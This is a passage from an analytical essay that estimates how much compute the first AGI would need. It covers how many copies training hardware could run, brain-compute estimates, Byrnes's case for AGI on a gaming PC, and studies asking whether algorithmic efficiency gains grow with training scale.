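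Better methods can partly replace the compute used to run a system. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. A much simpler version could also prove all nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

A newer model can change how much compute a solution takes within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI's unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours' worth of compute for each solution it found. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert that average into FLOP without knowing how many chips ran during those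 hours. Still, the release is evidence that not every first solution needs an enormous search. A sufficiently better model may find one with modest compute, and the same could be true of AGI.

### How many copies could the training hardware run?

When training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run the model. A training run of 1e28 FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64e6 seconds, needs hardware that performs:

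1e28 ÷ 8.64e6 ≈ 1.2e21 FLOP/s

Dividing this rate by the compute each copy needs gives the number of copies that can run at once.

| Compute per copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| 2e13 FLOP/s (the example model, one attempt at a time) | 58 million |
| 1e15 FLOP/s (the central brain estimate) | 1.2 million |
| 1e17 FLOP/s (100 times the brain estimate) | 12,000 |

The figure of 58 million is based on a fairly small model with a very large training run. To use 1e28 FLOP, a model with 200 billion active parameters would have to train on about 8e15 tokens, roughly 800 times as many as GPT-4 did. Under a common rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 1e28 FLOP would train a model with about 9 trillion parameters on 180 trillion tokens.

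At 50 tokens a second, each copy of that larger model would use about 9e14 FLOP/s, and the hardware could run about 1.3 million copies. If it took 100 parallel attempts to match one expert, those copies could do the work of about 13,000 experts. Developers often train smaller models on more data than they would under the rule, because smaller models take less compute to run, so the real number of copies could be higher.

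A longer training run requires fewer chips, which could then run fewer copies of the model. If the 1e28 FLOP took nine months instead of 100 days, the hardware could run about 420,000 copies at 1e15 FLOP/s instead of 1.2 million. The number would also fall if the chips were used less efficiently when running the model than in training. If they reached 40% of peak speed in training but only 15% when running the model, the hardware from the 100-day run would support about 430,000 copies.

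Several well-known forecasts assume that many copies of AGI would run at once when it first arrives. Davidson estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could perform about 3e18 FLOP/s. At 1e12 FLOP per token, it could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected about ten times as many copies with each new generation. If the next model had ten times the parameters and trained on ten times the data, it would take 100 times the compute to train but only ten times the compute to produce each token.

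Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested the equivalent of perhaps 100 million people.

*Counting AGIs* collects these forecasts and adds its own, using several methods. For a training run of 1.55e28 FLOP in 2028, it estimates 1.79 million copies if each needs as much compute as the human brain is estimated to use, but nearly 500 million if compute per token stays at GPT-4's level. Its estimates range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

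Much of this range comes from the difficulty of defining one worker. Some of the post's methods count the words a person types, reads or thinks, which gives about 1 to 13 tokens a second. At reading speed (roughly 5 tokens a second), the example model would use 2e12 FLOP/s, or 1/500 of the brain estimate. But models that produce text much faster than this still cannot do most expert work, so a model's token must often be worth much less than a person's.

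The post allows for this with a factor it calls capabilities per token. If an AI needs 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one, the post's brain-based estimate for 2030 would fall from about 22 million human equivalents to about 22,000.

In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, one reader argues that training hardware is the wrong limit on how many copies could run. A company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid every other customer for cloud computing, so AGI would soon run on most of the world's chips. Existing contracts for those chips would slow this shift. If the world has 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, running at 40% of peak speed, they could support about 80 million copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each, or 800,000 at 1e17.

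Another reader expects the first transformative AI to need every available trick and to take a huge amount of compute to run, perhaps with millions of copies making up one system. A third thinks this could well be true of the first AGI, but expects it to find ways to use much less compute within hours or days.

Forecasts of many AGI copies and forecasts of few partly describe different stages of development. A developer that gets expert-level work from its model by running 100 attempts at every task has built AGI, but can run only about 12,000 copies at 1e17 FLOP/s each. Running millions of copies becomes possible once each needs only about 1e15 FLOP/s. A developer racing its rivals would not wait for the compute requirement to fall that far, so there will probably be fewer copies of the first AGI than the best-known forecasts suggest. The main exception would be a new model so much better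 than its predecessors that it needs little reasoning time or repetition from the start.

### A 2023 forecast of affordable AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), two researchers with experience in AI and computer chips, estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. This is a stricter standard than AGI. They gave a 16% chance that running such a system would cost less than $25 an hour per human equivalent by then, assuming researchers had already worked out how to design it and teach it quickly. After accounting for other requirements, such as cheap robots, they put the overall probability at 0.4%.

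They estimated the brain's compute at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They were 80% confident that AGI would need compute within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They expected computer hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years.

Whether running an AGI would be affordable depends heavily on the brain estimate. OpenAI paid roughly $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, $25 an hour bought about 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15. After a hundredfold improvement, $25 an hour would buy 1e18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' two figures. Someone who started from Carlsmith's figure would conclude that existing hardware was already cheap enough and that only the software was missing.

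The forecast runs to 2043, so it is too early to score, but Astra's results give an early indication. Its two successful benchmark attempts cost about $15 per hour of working time, which would buy about 6e15 FLOP/s at 2025 prices. Unless OpenAI charged less than its costs, Astra used less than a ten-thousandth of 1e20 FLOP/s while solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

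An hour of Astra's work does not yet match an hour of an expert's, since Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems and cannot do most expert jobs. AGI may also need far more compute to run than Astra. But AGI could use about as much compute as Astra did on those problems and cost less than $25 an hour, so 16% looks too low.

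## Could the first AGI need no more compute than today's models?

The argument that the first AGI will be inefficient assumes that developers will reach it by using more compute than before. That assumption could fail if somebody finds a learning algorithm that uses compute far more efficiently than language models do, or if compute stops growing and developers reach AGI by improving the software instead.

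### AGI on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made a detailed case for the first possibility. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated the compute needed to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a higher bar than AGI. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run such a system at human speed, and an 85% chance that a PC on sale in 2033 could run it at at least a fifth of human speed.

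Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method of counting signals between brain cells, but chooses lower numbers. Carlsmith allowed for 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second. Byrnes thinks the top of that range assumes too many synapses and too high a firing rate, so he stops at 1e14. He also allows only 1 FLOP per signal, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. This gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s, about the speed of the PC's graphics chip, an Nvidia RTX 4090.

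Byrnes thinks the real requirement could be much lower, because simulating brain cells is a wasteful way to get the brain's results. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take it orders of magnitude more work. He guesses that programming the brain's learning method directly would take about 100 times less compute than simulating neurons, but he doesn't justify that number.

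The chip must also store the system's knowledge and read it quickly. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized thousands of books. He didn't change his probabilities, but 100 gigabytes would not fit in the chip's own 24 gigabytes of memory.

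Jacob Cannell, who has written about the efficiency of the brain, objects that graphics chips are badly suited to running brain-like systems. The chips reach full speed only on dense grids of numbers, but each neuron connects to only a tiny share of the others. Cannell calculates that filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the requirement to about 1e17 FLOP/s. Byrnes doubts that the brain's design saves that much computation. He estimates that the 2020 language model GPT-3 does a comparable amount of work with about a tenth of the compute that the brain's language areas use.

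If Cannell is right, running the system would take about a thousand RTX 4090s. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 larger chips, so even if Byrnes's estimate is a thousand times too low, AGI would still run on a small part of a leading developer's hardware.

Byrnes expects training to be cheap too. A person takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer, so training a brain takes only about twenty times as much compute as using it for a year. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a new kind of AI could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2.1e22 FLOP. Ten H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would finish in about a month:

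2.1e22 ÷ (10 × 2e15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.6e6 seconds

The rough estimate for Astra's training compute is about 75,000 times larger.

Byrnes's gaming PC estimate applies three years after the method for building AGI becomes widely known, so it doesn't directly describe the first AGI. But he doubts that the first one would need a giant cluster, because researchers try out far more ideas on small machines than on large ones. A startup or university group that found a much better algorithm might bring it to human level on its existing hardware.

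### Is a better algorithm what AI lacks?

Byrnes is confident that such an algorithm exists because he thinks the human brain runs one. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which suggests to him that it relies mostly on a single learning method. People later invented farming and computers with the same brain design that had evolved on the savannah. Shapira describes the AI that Byrnes expects as "actor-critic" reinforcement learning in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. In such a system, one part chooses actions, another predicts how well they will turn out, and both learn from the errors in those predictions.

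Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes argues that this makes them useful quickly but does little to help them go beyond what people already know. Children can do more than imitate. Those who grow up without a grammatical language will create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Byrnes also points out that the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, so its learning method can't be very complicated. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* draws the opposite conclusion, because the genome's few billion bits leave room for hundreds of millions of design decisions about the brain that evolution has refined. Nobody knows how many of those decisions affect learning, but if many do, there may be no simple algorithm to find.

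Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), also thinks language models are the wrong path to AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning in some other form. His view supports Byrnes's claim that AGI needs a new algorithm, but it doesn't imply that the algorithm would need little compute.

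Training compute figures give some support to the idea that AI lacks something other than compute. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute is right, a person uses about 1e24 FLOP by the age of thirty. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that much, Grok 4 about 500 times and Astra perhaps 1,600 times, yet none of them can do most expert jobs. If the brain estimate is right, some algorithm can reach human ability with far less compute than developers already use.

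The comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's compute. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the range from counting signals, Grok 4's training took only five times as much compute as a human lifetime. If the brain performs 1e21 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes about 600 times as much compute as Astra's training. Researchers might also need a lot of compute to find a design as good as the one that evolution produced in the brain, even if a single training run then took little.

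*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) argues that more compute can't make up for slow learning. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human players and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

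AlphaStar did reach the top league, because a computer can play a game against itself as often as its developer can afford. The argument is stronger for work that computers can't simulate and that leaves few records, such as psychotherapy or private negotiations. An AI that needed thousands of times more examples than a person does would never get enough of them, however many chips it had. The same problem arises when a job changes faster than the AI can learn it. The essay also claimed that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field. That is no longer true, because Astra has solved open Erdős problems.

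*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* questions whether people learn as fast as such comparisons suggest. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world, much as a language model learns about the world before developers train it for a particular task. This explains why people pick up a new skill quickly, but they still read much less text in their whole lives than a language model does in training. Someone who read 5 tokens a second without a break for thirty years would read about 5e9 tokens, roughly a two-thousandth of what GPT-4 trained on. People also learn from sights and sounds, so the real gap may be smaller.

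Developers can use more compute to close part of the gap in data efficiency between language models and humans, because larger models learn more from each example. But a commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* calculates from a scaling study that even unlimited parameters would cut the data a language model needs only about tenfold. The commenter estimates that models now need a thousand to a million times as much data as humans.

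In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests that models might learn more like people do if they had several trillion parameters and trained for relatively few steps. This new method would still need very large models, but it might not need a record training run. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take 3e24 FLOP, about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute.

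### Who would reach AGI first with a new algorithm?

Even if AGI could eventually run on a gaming PC, the first version might need a large cluster. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers would have a crude version of the new algorithm before an efficient one. A developer with a large cluster could make up for its flaws by using more compute or combining it with language models. The commenter expects such a developer to build a system that can automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) on a gaming PC.

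This reply supports the idea that a leading developer would build the first AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI would take more compute than today's models. The commenter suggests that early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. At Carlsmith's central figure, that is 1e27 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Astra. If an efficient version needed only the 2.1e22 FLOP that Byrnes suggests, a version 1,000 times less efficient would need about as much as GPT-4.

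Byrnes thinks there would be little time to scale up a crude version. He expects the new kind of AI to seem unimpressive until it is nearly finished, and guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. The commenter finds this implausible, because researchers needed many years to get from the basic idea of language models to today's models, even though the core of a modern one would fit in a 30-page guide.

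Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that language models' many efficiency gains came from features that brain-like AI would not share, especially their dependence on data and compute. If he is right, the first brain-like AGI might already be fairly efficient. But no such system exists to test this, and the history of language models is evidence that a simple idea can take years to improve.

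Leading developers could also take up a new algorithm very quickly. Astral Codex Ten notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. According to the post, they are likely to stay with language models for as long as scaling works, then try alternatives at whatever scale they have reached. If so, a new algorithm would probably start out on the largest clusters.

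If a new algorithm produced the first AGI with no more compute than today's models use, developers would know how to run a training job of that size but would have little experience with the algorithm. The first AGI could therefore be inefficient. Developers could quickly learn to make the algorithm more efficient if it also worked on a few chips, because each experiment would need little compute.

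None of this helps to predict when somebody will find the algorithm. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years". Skeptics can point out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex without learning how it works. Byrnes accepts this, but answers that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find, even when they would be very profitable, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example.

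Astral Codex Ten makes a rough forecast with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the wait for the next event will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. If T years have passed, the chance of another event within x years is:

x ÷ (T + x)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. The rule uses only the dates of two past advances. The next advance might fall short of AGI or need more compute than today's models, so the chance of reaching AGI this way within three to five years should be lower than 25%.

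### If compute stops growing

Developers could also reach AGI with no more compute than today's models use if they stop making training runs larger. High costs would probably slow this growth but not stop it, since chips would still get cheaper. Governments could stop it with a legal limit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

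After that, progress would depend on software, and past software progress may have depended on growing compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to methods that improve efficiency more at larger scales. Forethought calculates from the group's 2025 figures that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP.

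Those rates give very different waiting times if training compute stays at today's level:

| Software improvement needed for AGI | Years if efficiency doubles every 7 months | Years if it doubles every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 10,000× | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000× | 11.6 | 21.6 |

Progress could be slower than either rate, because nearly all the improvement at 1e18 FLOP came from the switch to the transformer, and developers can't count on another advance of that size. It could also be faster. The rough estimate for Astra's training compute is more than a billion times 1e18 FLOP, and researchers may not yet have found many of the methods that work at that scale.

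MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much faster progress, with the compute needed for a given capability falling roughly 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But this measures how quickly developers match what other models can already do. They can catch up faster by training on a stronger model's outputs, which wouldn't be possible for the first AGI.

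A long halt in compute growth would give developers more practice at training systems of the same scale. If compute stopped growing and AGI needed a 10,000-fold improvement in software, developers would have 7.8 to 14.4 years at the final scale. In that time, a developer could finish 10 to 19 nine-month training runs in a row. At recent growth rates, developers have only about 1.4 years in each tenfold range of compute.

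The first AGI should then be nearly as efficient as known methods allow, though it might still fall far short of the effective limit. If most of the improvement near the end came from a new algorithm, developers would have little experience with it, and the first AGI could again be inefficient.

### Evidence that would tell the routes apart

Byrnes thinks, for example, that language models will never found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. A larger language model doing this would be strong evidence against his view. His view would gain support if several more tenfold increases in compute did little to help models learn unfamiliar work.

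A small system that learned language and practical skills from about as much experience as a child gets would be strong evidence for a new algorithm, provided that it didn't learn from a larger model's outputs. The lack of such a system today is only weak evidence against such an algorithm, because Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to remain obscure until two years or less before superintelligence. If such a system does appear, first impressive results from a few dozen chips at a university would favor Byrnes's view, while results that appeared only on a leading developer's cluster would favor his critics' view.

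Evidence that compute had stopped growing would take longer to build up, because it would require several years without a larger run, not just one smaller run like GPT-5's. If models trained with the same compute kept improving at close to the old rate during those years, AGI could plausibly arrive through software improvements alone. If progress slowed sharply, past software gains probably depended on growing compute, and AGI with that much compute would be much further away.

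## Do better algorithms save more compute at larger scales?

Some methods save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. As developers scale up, these methods save a larger share each year, even when nobody invents anything new.

This affects how efficient the first AGI would be, because a method that wastes little compute in a small run could waste most of the compute in a run large enough to produce AGI.

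### Why a gain can grow with scale

With a compute-equivalent gain of f(C), a new method needs only C/f(C) to match an old method that uses compute C. Researchers usually measure performance in these comparisons by the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to fall as a power of training compute:

old method: reducible loss = A × C^(−a)

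new method: reducible loss = B × C^(−b)

Setting the two losses equal gives the gain:

f(C) = (A ÷ B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the new method's loss falls faster as compute increases, so the gain grows.

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to match an old run of 1e18 FLOP. If the two methods have equal exponents, it would also halve the compute needed to match a run of 1e28 FLOP. If instead a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2. It would be 100 times larger at 1e28 FLOP than at 1e18 FLOP, so the new method would need 1/200 of the old run's compute.

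The curves can also cross. A new method with a better exponent but a worse starting point performs worse than the old one in small runs and better in large ones.

### Which inventions made training more efficient?

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

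The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Part of the model or its training | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (how each artificial neuron responds to its input) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
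| Encoding of each token's position | sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalization (a step that rescales the numbers inside the network) | after each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | layer normalization to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Schedule for the size of those adjustments | several common schedules | under 1.05 |

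The changes together also improved efficiency less than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. Compared with an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. The researchers suggest that older parts work better with each other than with modern ones.

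Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and other changes raises the 7.9 to about 76. The 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. As compute grew, reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9.

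The gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a stricter threshold of 2.5. Extending the curves to the amount of compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. With these exponents, the gain from the newer components grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. Switching from SGD to AdamW also gave roughly the same gain at each scale tested.

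### An error that grows with scale

Developers must decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow about equally, which means roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. This finding is the basis of the Chinchilla rule. Kaplan's team erred partly because it studied small models.

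Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's formula for loss as correct and calculated the gain from switching rules:

gain = 1.85e-20 × C × (28,738 ÷ C^0.2482 + 20.34 ÷ C^0.0756)^6.512

| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 1e18 | 1.1 |
| 1e20 | 1.2 |
| 1e22 | 3.4 |
| 1e24 | 18 |
| 1e26 | 130 |
| 1e28 | about 1,100 |

A developer would hardly notice the error at 1e20 FLOP, but it would waste more than 99.9% of the compute at 1e28 FLOP, the amount Forethought assumes for ASARA. The last rows extend the formula far beyond the experiments it is based on, so their exact values are unreliable. Developers also corrected this error long before they reached 1e28 FLOP. But the example shows how a rule that works well at familiar scales can waste a lot of compute at larger ones.

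### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extended them to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. They added an estimate from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
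| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with about the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the two changes whose gains grow with compute account for 88% of the total. At 1e16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement attributed to ten years of Moore's law.

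The total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained if the earlier estimate of 22,000 is right. Better data and many small inventions that nobody tested could each account for some of it.

The total is also very uncertain. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured result at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Changes whose gains grow with scale still made up most of it.

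The final experiments took only three days on eight V100 chips. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that the researchers extrapolated to runs roughly 100,000 times larger than any they had tried. A gain that grows over the tested range could level off or grow faster beyond it.

The LSTM may also have performed worse than it could have. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned how strongly training adjusted each model's parameters, but they acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size could narrow the gap.

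The paper doesn't show which rule developers used to choose the size of their models. If many developers never used Kaplan's rule, the switch to the Chinchilla rule explains less of the historical progress.

Even so, the experiments are good evidence that one very important gain, from replacing LSTMs with transformers, grows with compute. The gain increased within the range tested, and other teams have estimated that it is 20- to 60-fold at larger scales. The evidence for the exact share of 88% is much weaker.

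### Other gains that may grow

The paper may have wrongly classed some changes as giving a constant gain. It counts mixture-of-experts models as a fixed 2x gain, but Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains over ordinary transformers, one estimating 7x at 1e22 FLOP and the other 20x at 1e20 FLOP. Both found that the gain increased with compute. Their estimates conflict, but if either is right, changes whose gains grow with compute account for even more of past progress.

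Optimizers are another possible exception. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes ADANA, an optimizer whose gain over AdamW increases with scale, up to about 1.4. Some optimizers that performed about equally well in small runs also performed differently in larger ones, where some got worse. This is consistent with the finding that AdamW has a constant gain over SGD, because the two papers compare different optimizers, but it means researchers can't assume a constant gain for every new optimizer.

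The gain from reinforcement learning probably also grows with scale, though nobody has measured it well. A model can learn from successful attempts only if it sometimes succeeds, and a small model may never solve the problems that a large one can learn from. Forethought notes that small models also stop improving at a lower level. Researchers have trouble isolating the effect of reinforcement learning because it comes after several other stages of training, each of which can change the result.

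### Why the rate of progress depends on the comparison

When gains grow with scale, two researchers can study the same models and report very different rates of software progress because they use different baselines. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year and change only the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, if compute grew at its historical rate, the design's gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so a researcher using that baseline would report no progress.

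Both calculations are correct. The comparison with an LSTM shows how much compute developers save by not using an LSTM. That saving grows as they scale up, even if nobody has found a better method since the year before.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this effect explains much of Epoch AI's well-known estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the well-tuned transformer, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or at most about 30% a year.

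He bases part of this number on guesses. He starts from the results of Gundlach and colleagues and adds a factor of two for inventions they left out. One reader lists more than a dozen such inventions, including the Muon optimizer, which the reader credits with a roughly twofold gain. Gundlach's team replied that it had covered only 2012 to mid-2023, the period of the estimate it was trying to explain.

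Another reader doubts that gains that grow with scale distorted Epoch AI's results. The data include models of many sizes from many years, so if newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the analysis should show no progress. But training compute rose steadily over those years, so the analysis can't easily separate the effect of a later date from that of a larger training run.

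Ho largely accepts the argument that the gains grow with scale. If better software makes the curve of capability against compute steeper, instead of only moving it left, part of the measured progress comes from scaling up. He still thinks software overall has improved about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. This is faster than Byrnes's rate partly because Ho also counts better data and post-training.

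In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues leave out this effect by fitting a straight line and assuming that better software never changes its slope. They acknowledge that the slope could change, but their data can't test this, so they leave it to future work.

### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements to language models into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help by a similar amount at low and high compute, while compute-dependent improvements give most of their benefit at high compute. The paper estimates the gain from each improvement using figures from published papers.

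| Improvement | Estimated gain | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | compute-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11 | compute-dependent |
| Sparse attention (comparing each token with only some earlier ones) | 4.8 to 7 | compute-dependent |
| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory when running a model) | 1 | compute-dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | compute-independent |
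| Layer normalization | 1.67 | compute-independent |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to carry out attention on a chip) | 1 | compute-independent |

FlashAttention runs operations two to four times faster but doesn't reduce their number, so it has a gain of 1. Multi-query attention also has a gain of 1 because it barely sped up training, though it made one part of a translation model run about 12 times faster.

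Josephson (2025), who worked on this study, describes its results in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He writes that compute-dependent improvements account for "perhaps ~99%" of the gains so far and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop the largest improvements. If so, developers could discover many of the best methods for AGI only once they had AGI-scale hardware.

A critic of the study replies that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention at a tiny scale. The experiments in the original papers used around 1e19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about three and a half hours at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute. The critic adds that such large advances are probably easier to spot than most, so they may be a poor guide to how researchers find smaller ones.

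The study's own figures support this objection. A transformer trained with 3.3e18 FLOP translated at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7e19 FLOP, about 23 times as much compute. The transformer's inventors didn't need a huge experiment to see that it worked, even though its advantage grew later.

Sanderson and colleagues say that "compute-dependent" refers to where researchers confirm an improvement's largest benefits, and that researchers may first discover the improvement in a small experiment. This answers the objection but weakens the case for large experiments, because a method can save much more compute at large scales and still be easy to find at small ones.

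Josephson also answers Tom Davidson, who pointed out that researchers can predict large-scale results from smaller experiments. Davidson added that progress hadn't slowed even though few developers could afford the largest runs. Josephson agrees that researchers don't need a full-size run for every idea, but argues that leading developers' "small" experiments have grown. One may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most academic researchers can get.

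Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests, using versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
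| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods made training less efficient in the smaller model and had almost no effect in the larger one. The researchers interpret this as the start of a benefit that would grow with scale. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements changed just as clearly, falling by almost half in the larger model. By this measure, those improvements also depended on scale, but they helped less as it increased.

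Two of the reported gains are also inconsistent with the study's own definition. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention each reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the same number of steps, so their gains should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96 and 0.93.

The tests also stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training takes about 600,000, and they covered only two similar model sizes, which can't establish a trend. They didn't measure the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is that the finished model needs less memory to run. The critic points out that researchers can calculate those memory savings without training a large model.

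The experiments therefore add little to the evidence from the comparison of transformers and LSTMs. Neither study shows that the largest gains were hard to find with little compute. If a method works well in small experiments and improves with scale, developers can adopt it before they build AGI, and the first AGI will benefit from it. The first AGI could still be inefficient if developers overlook methods that seem useless in small runs, or keep using familiar methods, like Kaplan's rule, that get worse as runs grow.

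### How much progress came from better data?

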